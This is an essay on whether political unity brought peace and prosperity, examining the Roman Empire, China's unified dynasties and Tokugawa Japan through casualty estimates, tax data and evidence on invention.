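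Fragmentation is most clearly to blame for the world wars, which started with rival governments attacking each other. But it is less clearly to blame for some of the deaths during those wars. The Ottoman government killed its own Armenian subjects during the First World War. Most Jewish victims of the Holocaust lived in countries that Germany had invaded, so the Nazis could not have reached them without an interstate war, but German Jews were already under Nazi rule. A single European government with the same ideology would have ruled all of them from the start.

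A single government over Europe would not have guaranteed smaller wars. The United States had a single government before its Civil War, which killed roughly 700,000 of its 31 million people, or more than 2 per cent, between 1861 and 1865. That share is within the range for Europe in the Napoleonic Wars, and the Civil War reached it in four years.

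## Did the Roman Empire bring peace?

Most of western and southern Europe has lived under one lasting government only once, under the Roman Empire. In the second century AD, the empire stretched from northern Britain to Syria and had about 60 million inhabitants. Edward Gibbon, who later praised the rivalry among modern Europe's states, wrote in 1776 that the human race had been happiest and most prosperous between the death of the emperor Domitian in AD 96 and the accession of Commodus in 180. In the passage, which *Ancient Rome* reprints, he credits the virtue and wisdom of Rome's absolute rulers.

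The historian Ian Morris makes a similar claim in *War! What Is It Good For?* (2014), but his version doesn't depend on good emperors. In the first chapter, *The Wasteland*, he points out that bad emperors ruled for more than half of the first century AD, yet the empire probably still became safer and richer. He borrows the economist Mancur Olson's comparison of rulers with bandits. A roving bandit takes everything and leaves, while a ruler is a "stationary bandit" who has to live off the same victims next year, so he has a reason to stop others from robbing and killing them. Morris accepts that Roman conquest was horrific, but he argues that the large state it created protected later generations. He doubts such a state could have been created more gently, because he finds hardly any ancient case of people forming a larger society without violence or the fear of it.

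Historians call this period the Pax Romana, or Roman Peace, and usually date it from 27 BC, when Augustus became the first emperor, to the death of Marcus Aurelius in AD 180. These dates are only a convention. Some provinces had seen little interstate war for generations before Augustus, since Rome had driven its rivals out of Sicily by 210 BC and controlled most of Spain by 133 BC. Wars on the frontiers never stopped for long. Romans closed the gates of the temple of Janus only when they were at peace everywhere, and Augustus boasted that they had been closed three times under him, compared with twice in all of Rome's earlier history.

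### The people Rome conquered

Tacitus, whose father-in-law commanded the Roman army in Britain, has a Caledonian chief called Calgacus complain that the Romans "make a wasteland and call it peace". The Romans claimed to have killed about 10,000 Caledonians in the battle that followed, in AD 83, and to have lost 360 of their own men.

Nobody knows how many people died in five centuries of such wars. *The Wasteland* suggests that the total may have exceeded five million and that the Romans may have enslaved even more. Ancient writers claimed that Julius Caesar killed a million of Gaul's three million men of fighting age in the 50s BC and sold another million as slaves. Three million such men would imply a total population of around twelve million, more than most modern historians accept, and Caesar had good reason to exaggerate his victories. But even a few hundred thousand deaths would have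 been a catastrophe for Gaul.

The emperor Trajan conquered Dacia, in modern Romania, in two wars between 101 and 106, during the period Gibbon considered the happiest in human history. One late source gives the number of prisoners as 500,000, though many historians suspect a copying error for 50,000. According to the historian Cassius Dio, Trajan celebrated with 123 days of games in which 10,000 gladiators fought.

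The conquered peoples hadn't been living in peace before Rome conquered them. At Danebury, a hillfort in southern England, attackers burned the gates twice, and after the second fire, around 100 BC, somebody dumped about a hundred bodies in pits. Roman writers had a motive to make their victims look savage, but some of the Greeks Rome conquered described the same disorder. An inscription from 58 BC honouring Philip of Pergamum referred to "constant mutual slaughter" in Asia, Europe and the islands.

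The conquests could have saved lives overall even if Roman rule reduced violence only slightly. If the empire had a steady population of 60 million and 4 per cent of its people died each year, a plausible rate for an ancient society, then 480 million people died over two centuries. Cutting the share of these deaths that were violent by one percentage point would have prevented 4.8 million violent deaths, about as many as the conquests may have caused.

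In *The Evolution of War*, Morris (2012) thinks the reduction was much larger. He guesses that 2 to 5 per cent of people in the great ancient empires died violently, compared with 10 to 20 per cent in Stone Age societies. For the farming civilisations of Eurasia between AD 200 and 1400, when empires kept breaking up, he guesses 5 to 10 per cent.

He calls this a guess himself, accurately, because he had no Roman statistics and placed the empires between the prehistoric rate and the twentieth century's 1 to 2 per cent. The Stone Age is also a poor comparison for judging Rome, because about two-thirds of the empire's people lived in the east, which had cities and kingdoms long before the Romans came. To know how many lives Rome saved there, we would need the rate of violent death in the Greek world around 200 BC, which nobody knows.

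### Rebellion in the provinces

Jews in Judaea rebelled against Rome in AD 66. Josephus, a Jewish general who went over to the Romans, put the dead at more than a million, about the population of the whole province by some modern estimates. Judaea rebelled again in 132, during the period that Gibbon thought so happy. According to Cassius Dio, the Romans killed 580,000 people in the fighting and destroyed 985 villages. Ancient numbers of this kind are usually unreliable, but in 2021 the archaeologists Dvir Raviv and Chaim Ben David compared these with surveys of abandoned settlements and judged them plausible. After the war, the Romans renamed the province and banned Jews from Jerusalem except on one day a year.

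Few other provinces suffered on this scale. Most revolts came within a generation or two of conquest, while people still remembered independence and were meeting Roman tax collectors for the first time. Gaul rebelled several times against Caesar and again in AD 21, and Britain rebelled under Boudica in AD 60, less than twenty years after the Roman invasion. Both gave Rome much less trouble afterwards. This fits Morris's view that most of the violence came early, though Judaea's worst revolts came later than one would expect from his account.

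Annexing a province changes how we classify violence there. When a legion burns a village on the frontier, it counts as interstate war, but once Rome has annexed the area, a similar attack counts as suppressing a revolt.

### Wars for the throne

Between 30 BC, when Augustus won the last civil war of the Republic, and the end of AD 192, Romans fought only one major war over who should be emperor. It began with the fall of Nero in 68. Four men held the throne in 69, and their armies fought two large battles in northern Italy. Soldiers looted and burned the city of Cremona for four days, and the main temple of Rome burned down during street fighting. But the war ended within about two years, and the next one didn't begin for more than 120 years.

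The next war, from 193 to 197, lasted longer. Septimius Severus defeated rivals in Syria and Gaul, and his troops besieged Byzantium, the future Constantinople, for nearly three years. The final battle, near Lyon, was clearly fought between two large parts of the army that was supposed to keep the peace. Dio reports 150,000 men on each side, which can't be right, because together they would have made up most of the Roman army.

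Civil war became normal in the third century. More than twenty men ruled as emperor between 235 and 284, and their own soldiers or rivals killed most of them. When generals marched their troops away from the frontiers to fight each other, outsiders invaded. The Goths killed one emperor in 251 and the Persians captured another in 260. A separate empire in Gaul lasted from 260 to 274, and rulers based in Palmyra, in Syria, controlled much of the east for a few years. Both regimes had their own armies and obeyed no higher authority, so the emperor Aurelian was arguably fighting interstate wars when he conquered them.

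The cause was hard to remove. As Morris explains, an emperor needed armies strong enough to collect taxes, suppress revolts and guard distant frontiers, but not strong enough to overthrow him. Rome also had no accepted rule for choosing the next emperor, so a general with several legions could always try to seize power. Severus is supposed to have told his sons on his deathbed to enrich the soldiers and ignore everyone else. In 2019, the engineer Joseph Saleh applied the statistics of machine failure to Roman emperors and found that about three in five died violently.

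### What peace looked like, and what it cost

People who lived far from the frontiers saw little of this fighting before the third century. Cities let their walls decay, and most new ones built none. Josephus gives King Agrippa II a speech urging the Jews not to rebel. Agrippa says that 500 cities in Asia Minor obey a governor who has no garrison, and that 1,200 soldiers are enough to hold Gaul. The speech is propaganda, but Agrippa's audience could have checked such claims with any traveller.

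The government's reputation did much to keep the peace. In AD 59, spectators from Pompeii and the nearby town of Nuceria started a fight at a gladiator show and drew their swords. The Nucerians complained to the emperor instead of taking revenge, and Rome banned Pompeii from holding such shows for ten years. Neither town had anything like a modern police force, but everyone knew that the emperor commanded about thirty legions.

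Almost all the surviving praise for the peace comes from educated people, who had the most to lose from disorder, though not all of them were born into comfort. The philosopher Epictetus, who told his pupils that Rome had provided "a great peace", had been a slave. Even during the peace, bandits attacked travellers on country roads, and soldiers extorted food and animals from villagers. Perhaps a tenth of the population was enslaved, and owners could legally beat their slaves, so a province could be at peace while many of its inhabitants lived with violence every day.

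The size of the army is better evidence of peace than the praise. Koyama estimates that the Roman Republic had 160,000 soldiers in 225 BC out of a population of 3 million, or 5.3 per cent. By AD 100, the empire had about 360,000 soldiers out of 60 million people, or 0.6 per cent, and most of them served on the frontiers. Part of this fall came from Rome adding huge populations that were never expected to supply soldiers at the Republic's rate, but the lower share still freed a great deal of labour.

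Richard Duncan-Jones, in *Money and Government in the Roman Empire* (1994), estimated that the army took about three-quarters of the imperial budget around AD 150, though some other estimates are lower. That share is as high as in most of the warring kingdoms of early modern Europe, but Rome's budget was small relative to its economy. In 2009 Walter Scheidel and Steven Friesen put the empire's total output at close to 20 billion sesterces a year. Duncan-Jones's figures for the army come to between 640 and 700 million, or a little over 3 per cent of that. Britain spent roughly the same share of its national product on its forces in 1913, in the middle of an arms race. So the Roman peace wasn't especially cheap, and the people who paid for it lived much closer to hunger than the British of 1913.

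### Ice, shipwrecks and skeletons

Morris reports that consumption per person typically rose by about 50 per cent in the first two centuries after a region joined the empire. That growth of 0.2 per cent a year is slow by modern standards but impressive for a society in which population growth tended to cancel out any gain. The estimate depends on physical remains, which are harder to interpret than they look.

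Smelting silver-bearing ore released lead into the air, and the wind carried some of it to Greenland, where snow buried it in yearly layers. In a 2018 study, Joseph McConnell and colleagues measured the lead in an ice core. They found that pollution fell during several of the Republic's wars, reached its highest ancient level in the first two centuries AD and dropped sharply when a great epidemic began in 165. The ice can be dated much more precisely than most ancient evidence. But the lead came from mining and smelting, mostly in western Europe, so we can't use it to tell how well a farmer in Egypt was eating. Rome also minted much of its silver to pay soldiers, so some of the lead reflects military spending.

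Divers have found over a thousand ancient shipwrecks in the Mediterranean, and the number in A. J. Parker's 1992 catalogue peaks in the first centuries BC and AD. More wrecks mean more voyages if the risk of sinking stayed the same, but that risk may have changed. Wrecks also became harder to find when shippers switched from clay wine jars, which survive on the seabed for two thousand years, to wooden barrels, which rot, so later trade looks smaller than it was. Trade was already heavy in the first century BC, during Rome's worst civil wars. Pirates were also a serious problem for part of that century, until Pompey cleared them from the sea in the summer of 67 BC.

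*The Wasteland* cites the height of skeletons as one sign that ordinary people got richer. But in 2008 Monica Giannecchini and Jacopo Moggi-Cecchi compared skeletons from central Italy and found that people were about two centimetres shorter in the Roman period than in the Iron Age before it, and that heights recovered in the Middle Ages. Childhood disease can stunt growth as badly as hunger, so the Romans may have had more possessions but worse health. The peace encouraged crowded cities and busy trade routes, which would have spread infections.

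Injuries on skeletons haven't yet settled whether violence fell, as Morris admits, though they ought to be the most direct test. A 2012 study of skulls in Tel Aviv found little change in violence over six thousand years. Another study, of skeletons from Peru, found more violence when large states were forming. This fits Morris's argument that conquest is bloody, but it isn't evidence about the peace afterwards in Rome. Many wounds never reach the bone, soldiers who died in battle seldom ended up in their home cemeteries, and many Romans of the first century AD cremated their dead. The missing bodies could bias the results in either direction.

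### Did unity slow invention?

Scheidel, who argues that Europe gained from Rome's disappearance, told Stanford that imperial monopolies provided peace and stability but tended to stifle experimentation and dissent because they tried to preserve the status quo. In one Roman anecdote, an engineer offered the emperor Vespasian a cheap way to move heavy columns. Vespasian paid him but declined to use the device, saying he had to feed the common people. In a divided region, the engineer could have taken his plans to another king.

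One refusal on one building site doesn't prove much, since emperors couldn't supervise every workshop. The history of the catapult is better evidence. In 399 BC, Dionysius of Syracuse gathered craftsmen from several countries to make weapons, including catapults, for his war against Carthage. The rival kings who succeeded Alexander the Great then paid engineers to improve them. In the late first century AD, by contrast, the Roman general Frontinus wrote that siege engines had reached their limit long ago and he saw no hope of improving them. He was wrong, since Trajan's army was using a new catapult with a metal frame within a generation. But a general in one of the rival Greek kingdoms would probably have been less complacent.

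The Romans did make technical progress in other fields. They built harbours with concrete that set under water and, near Arles, a flour mill with sixteen water wheels. Merchants could sell glass and pottery across the whole Mediterranean, which made it worthwhile to produce them on a large scale. Archaeologists such as Kevin Greene and Andrew Wilson have shown that earlier historians exaggerated the stagnation of Roman technology.

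But several of these techniques were older than the unified empire. Greek engineers probably invented the water mill before Rome conquered them, and craftsmen in the Levant started blowing glass at about the time Rome took over the region. The unified empire seems to have been better at spreading inventions than at producing them. That suggests a loss from the end of competitive discovery, though the empire's subjects may not have noticed for a long time because so many good ideas were left to spread.

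Political unity also gave Rome little reason to explore. Koyama notes that the Roman navy patrolled the sea and suppressed pirates but didn't search for new trade routes. The emperor had no rival on the Mediterranean that new routes would help him avoid.

Rome's unity can't be the only reason that the ancient world had no industrial revolution. Reason's *Good Riddance to the Roman Empire*, a favourable review of Scheidel's book, asks why political division took more than a thousand years to produce sustained growth if it was so useful. It answers that competition helps only when states have stable borders and governments strong enough to control local predators, which Europe didn't fully have until the seventeenth century. If that is right, a Mediterranean divided among rival kingdoms might have been no more inventive than the empire and much more dangerous.

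Gibbon praised the second century, but he saw another drawback of unity. When a bad emperor held power, he wrote, the world became "a safe and dreary prison for his enemies", because they had no other country to escape to. A European of Gibbon's own time who offended his king could flee abroad.

### When one state fails

A soldier on the Danube depended on taxes from rich provinces that might be a thousand miles away. This worked as long as one government controlled both the frontier and those provinces. After the Vandals captured Carthage in 439, the western emperors lost the revenue of North Africa, so they could pay fewer soldiers and lost more provinces as a result. A biography of St Severinus, written in the early sixth century, describes how the last garrison at Passau sent some men to Italy to collect everyone's pay. Enemies killed them on the road, and the rest of the garrison learned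 of it when the bodies washed up on the riverbank.

The losses went far beyond the army. In *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), Bryan Ward-Perkins argues that good pottery, tiled roofs and small coins became rare or disappeared across much of the West. In Britain, people stopped using the potter's wheel and were materially worse off than before the Romans arrived. The city of Rome shrank from perhaps a million inhabitants to a few tens of thousands. People had come to rely on distant specialists for everyday goods, so when the trade stopped, they no longer had the local skills to make those goods.

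Unity was only partly to blame for this. Epidemics and migrations from the steppe also hurt other parts of Eurasia, and they would have reached a Mediterranean divided into twenty kingdoms. But some of those kingdoms would probably have survived, as the Roman Empire's eastern half did. It had its own emperor, treasury and army from 395, and it outlived the western government by almost a thousand years.

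## Did China's unified dynasties bring peace?

China is a better test than Rome of whether unity brings peace. Nobody rebuilt the western Roman Empire after it fell, but new dynasties kept reuniting China, and a single government ruled it for 1,008 of the years between AD 0 and 1800. Historians can therefore compare several long periods of unity with the divided periods between them.

### Why China kept reuniting

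Ko and colleagues attribute China's unity to the direction its enemies came from. They argue that a severe threat from one direction favours one large state, while several smaller threats favour many states. Before 1800, every major invasion of China came from the north, where the nomads of the steppe could raise excellent cavalry. Western Europe was farther from the steppe, but over the centuries Vikings attacked it from the north, Arabs from the south and Magyars from the east.

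Suppose a region pays 100 in taxes, and holding its northern frontier costs 60. A single empire has 40 left over after paying for this. If two equal kingdoms share the region, each collects only 50. The northern kingdom can't pay for its defence, and the southern one is safe behind it and has no reason to help.

Now suppose that weaker enemies threaten both ends of the region, and that a nearby army can stop each of them at a cost of 20. Two kingdoms can manage this easily. An empire may not, because an army gets weaker the farther it marches from its base, so one army able to protect both ends might cost 110. The emperor could keep a second large army on the far frontier, but its general might then make himself a rival emperor, as Roman generals did. Long marches were hard to supply. The eleventh-century scholar Shen Kuo calculated that a soldier needed one porter to carry supplies for an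 18-day march and three for a 31-day march.

Ko and colleagues tested the theory on 203 decades of Chinese history. Each extra nomadic attack was associated with a probability of unity that was 1.2 percentage points lower in the same decade and 2 points higher in the next. Unity tended to last once a dynasty had achieved it, so these small effects accumulate. In the long run, each extra attack per decade is associated with a probability of unity that is 6.3 points higher, or 8.3 points higher in a version that also allows for unity's effect on the number of attacks. Ko and colleagues also used droughts and floods to isolate the effect of the attacks. This gave an estimate of 20.4 points, but they warn against trusting it because bad weather could have affected unity in other ways.

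The location of China's capitals also fits. Either Beijing or Chang'an (modern Xi'an), both close to the northern frontier, was the capital for 84 per cent of the years when China was united. Under the early emperors, only about 4 per cent of the population lived in the region around Chang'an, so they can't have chosen it for its tax revenue.

But China might have unified even without the nomads. *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2020) simulated wars between small territories, using real data on terrain and farmland. In the simulations, China tended to unify and Europe tended to stay divided, even though China is more mountainous. Northern China has one vast fertile plain, while mountains and seas separate Europe's best farmland into several regions of similar size.

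Nomads also united China by conquering it. Chen and Ma (2023), in *States and Wars*, count 92 regimes that had their capital south of the Great Wall between 221 BC and 1911, 33 of them with nomadic or semi-nomadic origins. These include the Mongol Yuan dynasty and the Manchu Qing dynasty, which ruled two of the largest Chinese empires. Ko and colleagues get similar results when they allow for periods of nomadic rule, so conquest probably doesn't explain the whole correlation. But the human toll of China's unity includes the people who died in these invasions.

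### How often China fought

Unified China fought its neighbours about as often as England and France fought wars with other states. *Violent Conflict and Political Development Over the Long Run* (Dincecco and Wang, 2018) cites Hoffman's finding that early modern China was in an interstate war in 56 per cent of years, compared with 53 per cent for England and 52 per cent for France.

This comparison is unfair to China, because it compares a whole region with single states in another. By Tilly's count, a great-power war was under way in Europe in more than three-quarters of the years in both the sixteenth and the eighteenth century. So China spent more years at peace with outsiders than Europe spent without war among its own states. Most Chinese people also lived far from the fighting. A campaign in Mongolia hardly affected a rice farmer near Guangzhou, except through his taxes.

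Most of the fighting in China was internal. Dincecco and Wang collected 1,468 land conflicts in China and 856 in Europe between 1000 and 1799. More than 65 per cent of the Chinese conflicts were rebellions or civil wars, while most of the European ones were battles or sieges between rival states. Regional elites led over a fifth of the Chinese conflicts, and another 30 per cent were mass revolts. Nomads were the enemy in more than 80 per cent of China's external conflicts, which leaves at most about 100 with other foreign enemies in eight hundred years.

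The two totals don't establish that China was more violent, because they come from different reference works and count a skirmish the same as a campaign that killed a million people. The high share of internal conflicts is partly due to how conflicts are classified, as it was in Rome's provinces. The Mongols who attacked southern China in the 1270s were foreign invaders, but the Chinese peasants who rose against Mongol emperors in the 1350s counted as rebels against their own government.

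### How many people died

Ko and colleagues count five Chinese wars before 1750 with more than five million deaths each, compared with two in Europe. Their count relies on a compendium by the writer Matthew White.

This contrast depends partly on how historians divide wars. When an empire collapses, they often treat decades of fighting, famine and banditry as one event, while similar violence among 85 European states might count as a dozen separate wars. China also had more people than western Europe, so five million deaths were a smaller share of its population.

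A more serious problem is that many of the Chinese figures rest on falls in official population counts. The government counted people to tax and conscript them, and it couldn't count those in provinces it no longer controlled. After the Han dynasty collapsed in AD 220, the official total fell from more than 50 million to 7 million. Ko and colleagues prefer a modern estimate of 23 million for the late third century, which reduces the number of missing people from at least 43 million to at least 27 million. Even the lower number isn't a death toll from violence, because it includes people who died of hunger or disease and children who would have been born in peacetime.

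The death toll of the An Lushan Rebellion is the most famous example of this error. An Lushan commanded a large part of the Tang dynasty's frontier army, so he posed the same kind of danger as the generals who overthrew Roman emperors. Officials registered about 53 million people in 755, when he rebelled, but only about 17 million in 764, the year after the rebellion ended. Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) lists the difference, 36 million, as deaths, though Pinker acknowledges that the figure is controversial. But the registers also shrank because governors in the north-east, who had kept their armies after the peace, stopped sending population returns, and because many peasants had moved south or were hiding from the tax collector on large estates. White later cut his own estimate to 13 million.

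Genghis Khan's Mongols attacked northern China in 1211, and his grandson Kublai completed the conquest of the south in 1279. Ko and colleagues quote an estimate that the population fell by about 30 million, or a third, between 1223 and 1292. The official counts again show a steeper fall. The Jin dynasty, which ruled the north, recorded more than seven million households in 1207, while the Mongols recorded about one million in much the same area in the 1230s. But Mongol nobles had taken many peasants as private dependants and kept them off the tax rolls.

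The Mongol conquest is poor evidence against unity, because China was divided when it began. The Song dynasty, which ruled the south, helped the Mongols destroy the Jin in 1234 and then had to face them alone. A united China might have resisted better, though the Mongols defeated several other large empires.

Unity had more to do with the disaster of the mid-seventeenth century, when perhaps 25 million people died. The Ming dynasty raised taxes to fight the Manchus beyond its north-eastern frontier during years of drought and epidemics, and hungry peasants and unpaid soldiers rebelled. One rebel army took Beijing in 1644. The Manchus drove it out, founded the Qing dynasty and spent almost forty years conquering the rest of the country. The strain of a war on one frontier helped to bring down the government of all China. But nobody can tell how many of the dead would have died from the drought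 even without the war, and eyewitness accounts do little to settle the question. One survivor's diary reports 800,000 dead in Yangzhou in 1645, almost certainly more than the city's population.

The Taiping war of 1850–1864 was probably the deadliest civil war in history. Its leader, Hong Xiuquan, who believed he was the younger brother of Jesus, captured Nanjing in 1853, and his followers held it for eleven years. Common estimates put the deaths at 20 to 30 million, or 5 to 7 per cent of China's population, mostly from hunger and disease. Comparing official population counts from before and after the war gives much larger losses, but registration had broken down in the war zone, and some totals left out whole provinces.

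Hong had his own army, officials and taxes, and he obeyed no higher authority. One could therefore call the Taiping war an interstate war for most of its length, like the Roman emperor Aurelian's war against the breakaway empire in Gaul. Either way, two centuries of Qing rule did not prevent it.

### Low taxes and a long internal peace

The Qing brought a long peace to most of China between the early 1680s and the White Lotus rebellion of 1796. No major war reached the Chinese heartland in that period, and the population roughly doubled in the eighteenth century.

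The Qing dynasty was fighting beyond the heartland for much of this time. In the 1750s its armies destroyed the Zunghars, the last great nomadic power on the steppe. The nineteenth-century Chinese historian Wei Yuan estimated that the Qing army killed 30 per cent of the Zunghar people and smallpox killed 40 per cent, while many of the rest fled. These figures are rough guesses, but they show that the peace Chinese farmers enjoyed had victims elsewhere, as Rome's peace did.

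Chinese farmers also paid much less tax than Europeans. Ko and colleagues compare revenue per person in grams of silver:

| | 1700 | 1750 | 1780 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 10.4 | 11.8 | 9.2 |
| European average | 52.1 | 58.0 | 77.3 |
| Europe's figure divided by China's | 5.0 | 4.9 | 8.4 |

Their text describes European taxes as "roughly four times higher", but by these figures they were about five times as high as China's in 1700 and 1750 and more than eight times as high in 1780. Silver may have bought more in China, so they also compared taxes with the cost of a year's bare subsistence for one person. In 1750 the average European paid 27 per cent of this cost, or more than three months' subsistence, while the average Chinese person paid 6 per cent, or about three weeks'.

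The real gap is uncertain because these figures exclude the local taxes, feudal dues and Church tithes that Europeans also paid, and the unofficial surcharges that Chinese county officials collected and that never reached Beijing. Still, the surcharges would have to be very large to close a fivefold gap.

In Ko and colleagues' model, an emperor keeps taxes low because this is a cheap way to prevent revolts, whereas rival kings need the money for their armies. In *Political Institution and Long Run Economic Trajectory* (2012), Ma adds that a dynasty with a monopoly of power could take a long view, and that low taxes helped private business grow. But Ma also thinks that the emperor's lack of information about distant places and his officials' poor incentives limited institutional change.

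Low taxes were a benefit of unity while peace lasted, but they also left the government weak for its size. The Qing took in twice as much silver as the French crown in 1700, but only 1.4 times as much in 1780, from about twelve times as many people. The political scientist Yuhua Wang, in Broadstreet's *Why War Didn't Make the Chinese State*, puts Qing taxes at no more than 1 per cent of the economy. When the Taiping rebelled, the government had to let provincial leaders raise their own armies, and it never fully got that power back.

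### The Warring States and the Song

China was divided during some of its most inventive periods. During the Warring States period (475–221 BC), several kingdoms fought for survival, and scholars and officials moved between their courts in search of better jobs. Shang Yang, for example, left the state of Wei for its rival Qin in about 361 BC, and his reforms helped make Qin the strongest of the kingdoms. According to Chen and Ma, the most successful methods of government in this period included appointing officials in place of local lords, promoting people for military merit, standardizing law codes, and keeping registers of land and households. This was an unusually pure case of competitive discovery, and these methods shaped China for the next two thousand years.

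The competition ended when Qin conquered its last rival in 221 BC. Eight years later, according to the historian Sima Qian, the first emperor ordered officials to burn most works of philosophy. Modern historians doubt that the officials burned as much as Sima Qian suggests. But a philosopher who disliked the order could no longer take his books to another Chinese court.

In *War and State Formation in Ancient China and Early Modern Europe* (2005), the political scientist Victoria Hui argues that this outcome was not inevitable. She says Qin won through domestic reforms and ruthless strategy, while European kings often weakened themselves by relying on mercenaries, loans and the sale of offices. If she is right, rivalry between states can produce a universal empire as well as prevent one. This is a problem for anyone who values war-driven competition, because the wars may eliminate every competitor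 but one.

The Warring States are also a counterexample to the idea that rivalry makes rulers share power. Dincecco and Wang argue that Europe's elites won parliaments because they could threaten to move abroad and because their kings feared attack from several sides. Tanner Greer replies in *Why Didn't China Give Birth to Democracy?* (The Scholar's Stage) that the Warring States and sixteenth-century Japan met both conditions but developed no parliaments. The Qin regime that emerged from this rivalry controlled its subjects more tightly than any later dynasty. Greer's objection is convincing, and it suggests that being able to flee may protect people without necessarily giving them a vote.

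Song China (960–1279) is the best example of invention among rival states. The Song couldn't conquer the powerful states to its north, first the Liao and then the Jin. In this period Bi Sheng made movable type in the 1040s, Shen Kuo described the magnetic compass, and Song armies experimented with bombs and fire lances, the forerunners of guns.

The Song and the Liao signed a treaty in 1005 under which the Song paid yearly silver and silk for peace, and it held until the 1120s. Movable type and the compass date from this period, which fits poorly with the engine reading, in which the gains fade without war. But this is not a clean test, because the Song had a large army, feared the Liao and fought several wars against Western Xia in the north-west. The Song also governed most of the region's people, so their large internal market could equally explain the inventions.

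Fear of attack didn't make the Song state strong enough to survive. In 1069 the emperor Shenzong and his minister Wang Anshi began reforms to build up the army and centralise taxes. Powerful politicians had the reforms abolished in 1085, and in 1127 the Song lost the north to the Jin. Yuhua Wang's study of 137 politicians suggests that opponents of the reforms tended to have relatives concentrated in one area. It was cheaper for them to protect their families locally than to pay for a national army. This matches wider evidence that a threat strengthens a state only if its elites are willing to fund it.

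### Unity, low taxes or missing rivals?

Chinese invention seems to have slowed under the Ming and Qing, at least compared with Europe's. Unity alone can't explain the slowdown, because the Tang dynasty had also united China, and its craftsmen developed woodblock printing and its alchemists found a recipe for gunpowder.

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues suggest that unity played a more limited role. They argue that civil service examinations on the Confucian classics could train officials to run a farming society efficiently but could not start a scientific revolution. A single examination system also gave ambitious young men across the empire the same reason to study the same books. This is plausible, but the Song dynasty used these examinations too.

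The effects of a lack of refuges are easier to trace in individual books. In 1637 Song Yingxing published *The Exploitation of the Works of Nature*, an illustrated guide to techniques from mining to papermaking. It became so rare under the Qing that Chinese scholars who wanted to reprint it in the 1920s had to rely on a Japanese edition. The book survived because Japan was outside Qing rule, much as Galileo's survived in Leiden, beyond the Pope's control.

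Low taxes probably explain less. A government that collects 1 per cent of the economy can't build many roads or arsenals. But European governments spent most of their much higher taxes on war, and private inventors built most of the machines that transformed the cotton industry. Low taxes were also partly a result of unity and the lack of strong rivals, so they aren't a wholly separate cause.

The absence of rivals is a good explanation for China's lag in weapons, because the pace of Chinese progress in gunnery depended on the type of enemy. China had the first guns, in the late thirteenth century, and the Ming founder used them against his rivals. After the mid-fifteenth century the Ming mostly faced nomads, against whom heavy guns were less useful, and by the early sixteenth century Portuguese cannon were clearly better than Chinese ones. When China had to fight Japanese armies in Korea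 in the 1590s and the Manchus soon afterwards, its gunners narrowed the gap by copying European designs. The gap widened again once the Qing had defeated their main enemies, and Chinese soldiers kept their matchlock muskets after European armies had switched to flintlocks. These changes are harder to explain by the examinations or the Confucian classics, which stayed broadly the same while the enemies changed. The pattern also fits the tournament model, but it explains little about spinning or steam.

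Ko and colleagues conjecture another explanation for the slowdown. When most technical knowledge was held only in memory, skills were lost when the craftsmen who had them died. A population can take a century to develop new techniques and then lose them in a decade of famine and war. If China's population collapsed more often than Europe's, Chinese inventors had to start again more often. Large-scale violence, rather than too little fighting, would then have caused the slowdown.

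### Tokugawa Japan

Japan had a longer internal peace than Qing China without a fully unified government. After more than a century of civil war, the Tokugawa family took control in 1603, and its heads held power as shoguns, or military rulers, until 1868. In *Geopolitics and Asia's Little Divergence*, Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng (2016) point out that the shogun governed only about 15 per cent of the country himself. Some 260 lords governed the rest, with their own armies, taxes and laws.

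The shogun was strong enough to stop these lords from fighting. His lands produced about three times as much as those of the richest lord. He sent spies into their domains, restricted marriages between their families and held their wives and heirs hostage in his capital, Edo (modern Tokyo). No lord could conduct his own foreign policy. The shogun's armies crushed a large rebellion at Shimabara in 1638, and no major war followed for more than two centuries. Peasants often protested, but few of the protests caused many deaths.

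Japan is therefore close to the divided but peaceful region that would test the engine reading, though the lords did have a superior. Japanese gunsmiths had been among the best in the world in the late sixteenth century, but their muskets changed little after the civil wars ended, much as that reading predicts. The domains still competed in other ways. They developed silk, paper and sugar to sell in Osaka and Edo, and some issued their own money. Japan grew richer and more commercial, but did not industrialise.

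It's hard to know whether peace caused this. The shoguns also banned Japanese ships from going abroad, and until the 1850s only Chinese and Dutch merchants could trade at Nagasaki, the one major port open to foreigners. Isolation may have slowed invention as much as the lack of war did. In 1853 an American naval squadron sailed into Edo Bay and demanded that Japan open its ports. Four domains overthrew the shogunate in 1868, and within a few years the new government had introduced a national land tax, conscription, compulsory schooling and a railway. The American ships both threatened Japan and ended its isolation, so we can't tell from its later growth which mattered more.

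China's experience shows that powerful rivals were not enough to bring rapid reform. Britain defeated China in 1842, eleven years before the Americans reached Edo, yet China's reforms were slower and more limited than Japan's. Koyama and colleagues attribute this to size. Japan was small enough for one government to organise both defence and reform, and its elites agreed fairly quickly that they needed such a government. China had to defend its coast against European navies and its land frontier against Russia. It needed strong provinces to build schools and railways, but the stronger they became, the less they contributed to the common defence. Reform went well in some areas, and China's best shipyards and arsenals were ahead of Japan's main one until the 1880s. But in 1877, five years after Japan's first railway opened, the authorities tore up China's first working line amid local unrest.

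Japan changed from a league of domains to a central state with few deaths by Chinese standards. The civil war of 1868–1869 killed several thousand people. But a central government with a conscript army could also fight abroad, and in 1894 Japan went to war with China.

### How firm is the evidence on violence?

Unity reduced war between rival states inside China almost by definition. It is less certain whether unity also reduced attacks from outside. Broadstreet reports that most of China's external conflicts between 1000 and 1799 took place in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, and links them to a warm climate that made Chinese harvests worth stealing. But the Song, the Jin and later the Mongols held different parts of China in those centuries, so division could explain the pattern just as well. Ko and colleagues link nomadic attacks to drought, which fits poorly with the harvest explanation.

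The statistics on nomadic attacks suggest that unity gave China only brief relief. In the decade after China reunited, the nomads attacked about two fewer times than otherwise expected. Over three decades the estimated effects almost cancel out, so a dynasty that had been in power for a generation faced about as many attacks as a divided China. These estimates are imprecise, but they don't support the idea that unity deterred the nomads for good.

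Another weakness of comparing united and divided periods is that wars affected whether China was united. *States and wars*, another version of Chen and Ma's paper, finds that internal rebellions and wars with nomads were associated with greater unity, while wars between China's farming states were associated with lasting division. Some of the violence in united periods may therefore have helped cause the unity.

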